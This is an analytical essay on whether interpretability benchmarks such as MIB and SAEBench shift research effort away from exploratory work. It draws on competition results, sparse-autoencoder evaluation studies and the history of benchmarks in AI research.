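Good evidence of displacement would include researchers who dropped a project because it had no benchmark score, or reviewers who rejected papers for lacking one. Another sign would be a larger increase in work on a suite's tasks than on similar tasks outside it. This comparison works badly for MIB because circuit research already focused on a few familiar tasks before MIB adopted some of them.

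### Who entered the competition

The 2025 competition on MIB provides the closest thing to a count of people who responded to the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists four teams and ten methods. Three teams entered a total of eight methods on the circuit track, and one entered two on the variable track. These numbers overstate the breadth of the response, because two of the teams had nine members each and shared eight of them, and a third included two of the competition's organisers.

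The table compares the best earlier method with the best entry on some of the tests. Higher scores are better for CPR and accuracy, and lower scores are better for CMD.

| Test | Measure | Best earlier method | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | CPR | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 | CPR | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Indirect objects, Llama 3.1 | CPR | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma 2 | CPR | 3.20 | 3.01 |
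| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | CMD | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| A city's continent, Llama 3.1 | Accuracy | 75% | 84% |
| A city's language, Llama 3.1 | Accuracy | 63% | 72% |

The first two CPR gains came from combining existing methods. Philipp Mondorf's team averaged four importance scores for each connection, three from forms of edge attribution patching and one from a slower method. Yaniv Nikankin's team, which had the best result on Llama 3.1 in the third row, changed how connections are chosen after scoring. It recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training examples and discarded connections that seemed to help in some samples and hurt in others. This generally gave strong CMD scores, despite the bad result on multiple choice.

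The third team on the circuit track tried a less familiar method that scores whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. On the indirect-object task, its CPR was 2.24 in GPT-2 small but only 0.35 in Qwen 2.5. The organisers found no clear winner overall and didn't compare how much computing each method needs.

Most of this is what Kuhn would call puzzle-solving. The entrants improved known methods on known tasks, as leaderboards encourage. But two or three groups doing this for one competition is very weak evidence that the field has shifted. It remains unclear how many entries MIB has received since, how many people use the open tools for drawing attribution graphs, and how often reviewers ask for a benchmark score. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether scored work is displacing exploratory work.

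### When a flexible method finds everything

The gains on the variable track came from adding non-linear steps to distributed alignment search (DAS), and the organisers were cautious about the winners. Ordinary DAS looks for fixed directions in a model's activity, so it can only rotate the activity before swapping part of it, while a non-linear version can also bend it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the bending, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task.

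Two of the assumptions explain most of the result. The first is that a network's activity at each layer contains all the information about the input. The second is that, for any given output, some pattern of activity at each layer will produce it. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the activity, calculate what the algorithm would answer, and insert whatever activity makes the network give that answer. The swap succeeds, but the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

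The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used the indirect object identification task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and looked for a variable encoding which of two names appears again later in the sentence. With a flexible map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began learning the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before, during and after that point. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only once the model had finished training, so their scores at least reflected what the model had learned.

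This is a problem for anyone looking for a variable that may not be linear, like the carry in addition, since a flexible enough method would find it in any network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. The extra steps in the competition were much simpler, and the larger of them operated only during training, so the entries were probably far from this extreme. The organisers still want further checks that the variables are in the model. Ranking entries by accuracy alone gives entrants a reason to add flexibility but none to run those checks.

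### The race to improve sparse autoencoders

In research on sparse autoencoders, effort has followed a score much more clearly, even without an official leaderboard. Researchers who designed a new autoencoder usually showed that it reproduced a model's activity more accurately than its rivals for the same number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) reports that this trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features dominated autoencoder development, while results on interpretability were often inconclusive or secondary.

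One common measure of accuracy is the share of the model's performance that the autoencoder's version recovers. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 when experimenters set the activity to zero, and is 2.4 with the autoencoder's version. The autoencoder has recovered (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2) = 0.95 of the performance. An infinitely large autoencoder could score perfectly with only one feature active at a time, by having a separate feature for every possible pattern of activity, but it would explain nothing about the model.

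Real autoencoders have a milder version of this problem, called feature absorption. A text about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. An autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by turning the "mammal" feature into "any mammal except a pig". This improves its score but misleads anyone who takes the feature to mean "mammal".

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders, in seven designs, and compared them on eight measures to find out whether better scores meant better autoencoders. One design, Matryoshka, trains nested sets of features, so that a small set of general features has to work on its own as well as with the more specific ones. Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven on the old trade-off when few features were active, but in the usual range of sparsity it did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption.

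Competing on the old trade-off was still useful. The original design came last on it, and every newer design also beat the original on absorption and on three measures of how well features keep separate concepts apart. The old score was therefore a fair guide to whether the field had improved on its starting point, though it didn't help much in choosing among the newer designs. Matryoshka was also developed while the old score was in use, and was described in December 2024, three months before the SAEBench paper. It is impossible to tell whether the score discouraged others from trying similar ideas.

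SAEBench exposed the weakness of a narrower benchmark, and in May 2026 one of its builders tested SAEBench itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial activity generated from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to construct an autoencoder that is perfect by definition. SAEBench's measure of "spurious correlation removal" ranked this perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 Chanin had trained. Another measure, "targeted probe perturbation", often gave an autoencoder worse scores the longer it trained. Both are among the five measures on which Matryoshka had done best, so the case for that design now rests mainly on the other three.

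Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders, three times each, to test which measures could tell them apart. Only seven of 34 measures could do so with confidence, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On many of the others, a different autoencoder came out best in each of the three training runs. This helps explain why people competed on reconstruction. Someone who wants to know whether a small change helped will prefer a measure that gives a clear result, even if it measures something slightly different from what they want to know.

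Chanin worries that researchers put effort into changes that only look better on a noisy measure, and concludes that the field needs better benchmarks. This is evidence for step 6, but the effort moved from one way of improving autoencoders to another. Nobody has shown that these researchers would otherwise have done case studies.

### What benchmarks did to AI research

The most worrying precedent is the history of AI. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) draws on interviews with 45 people and an analysis of 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. In its account, AI from 1956 to the late 1980s was rather like the fields Kuhn describes before a paradigm, with a few leaders running separate schools based on different theories of intelligence. DARPA, the American military's research agency, gave them large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the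 expertise to judge the work, and one history of the agency says they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations. The promised advances didn't arrive, and the funding dried up in the late 1980s.

In 1987 DARPA held a contest in transcribing speech, scored by the share of words that each program got right on new recordings. A statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules, and it won decisively a year later, when five more teams competed. Such models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Contrary to critics' fears, the benchmark showed the value of an approach that the experts had neglected.

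For about 25 years after benchmarks arrived, several families of methods still competed, and journals still judged them on qualities besides accuracy, such as how much data they needed. This changed after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Papers on neural networks multiplied while the number on rival methods stayed roughly flat, so the rivals' share fell. Koch and Peterson count this as a decline, because a method that doesn't grow in a rapidly growing field becomes less relevant.

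They partly blame benchmarks. Papers had come to almost need a record score to get into the main conferences, so the safest plan was to make a small change to the current best-scoring method. But neural networks also gained far more than other methods from graphics chips and huge datasets, which a few companies could best afford. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion. Companies liked that larger networks reliably scored better, whereas new ideas might fail. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint on the same history, adds that benchmarks and neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks excel at, and because nobody could see how the networks worked, it became harder to judge research in any other way.

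Few of these conditions hold in interpretability so far. No method has won by a margin like AlexNet's, and there is no obvious way to make a lot of money from a higher CPR. Interpretability findings are also easier to judge without a score, since readers can examine and criticise an attribution graph. The history does show how benchmarks could displace exploratory work if one method pulled far ahead and conferences began to demand record scores.

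Machine learning shows how much shared benchmarks can achieve. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to lock away their test data, because people who can see a test will tune their methods to it. Machine learning researchers put the data on the internet instead, and the benchmarks worked anyway. Koch and Peterson agree that benchmarks sped up the field, but they consider it unanswerable whether science done this way is better or worse than freer exploration.

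### Ideas that become useful later

A benchmark could also do harm that paper counts would miss, by depriving ideas of support before anyone can see their value. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow the biological term "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another, as when bones that were once part of the jaw became part of the mammalian middle ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if somebody keeps them alive in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues argue that fewer ideas survive when a field judges progress by a single kind of score.

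One of their examples is the LSTM, a kind of neural network published in 1997. Researchers mostly turned to other methods that did better on the benchmarks of the time, but the LSTM later powered voice assistants. Another is translation by neural networks, which people tried in the 1990s but which took over only around 2014. It isn't clear that benchmarks were at fault in either case. Without enough data and computing power, early neural translation would probably have done badly on any fair test. Their third example suggests that exploratory work could still succeed. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, made no claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

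These ideas all survived, and the ones that didn't are hard to name. Lotfi and colleagues concede this, and compare their position to protecting species without knowing which will matter. That is a sensible reason to keep some research free of scores, but it isn't evidence that interpretability has already lost anything, and they give no figures for the field.

They also apply their argument to interpretability, where they think people have to decide together what counts as "interpretable", whereas whether a photograph contains a bird is a fact about the photograph. Benchmarks would therefore speed up progress towards whichever definition caught on first. This is convincing for questions like how simple an explanation should be, but less so for mechanisms, since whether Claude 3.5 Haiku computes "Texas" on the way to "Austin" is a fact about the model, even if it is harder to check than a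 bird in a photograph.

### Fashions and laboratories

Researchers can abandon a line of work for reasons unrelated to leaderboards. Pat Langley, who edited the first machine learning journal, told Koch and Peterson that the field was prone to fashions, and their counts of papers support this. Decision trees were popular around 1990, support vector machines in the mid-1990s and certain Bayesian models in the 2000s. Benchmarks were in use throughout, and several of these methods were about equally accurate, so scores alone can't explain these shifts.

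Sparse autoencoders have a similar history. They became popular after 2023 because early studies found features that people could understand, not because they had topped a leaderboard. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving them lower priority, partly because of disappointing results in its own tests on practical tasks. No public ranking contributed to the decision, and MIB could not have, since it appeared the following month.

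Laboratories also steer research through the tools they give away. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. SAEBench and Chanin's audit both concentrate on the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2B, and AxBench and MIB also use Gemma 2 models. A model is much easier to study when somebody has already trained the tools for it, so a release like this can narrow a field's attention even without a ranking.

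Exploratory work attracts followers too. Within five months of Anthropic publishing its attribution graphs, researchers from five organisations had written a joint review of the method. The competition on MIB drew four overlapping teams in the same year. The two numbers measure different things, but they are not evidence that the leaderboard attracted more interest than exploratory work in 2025.
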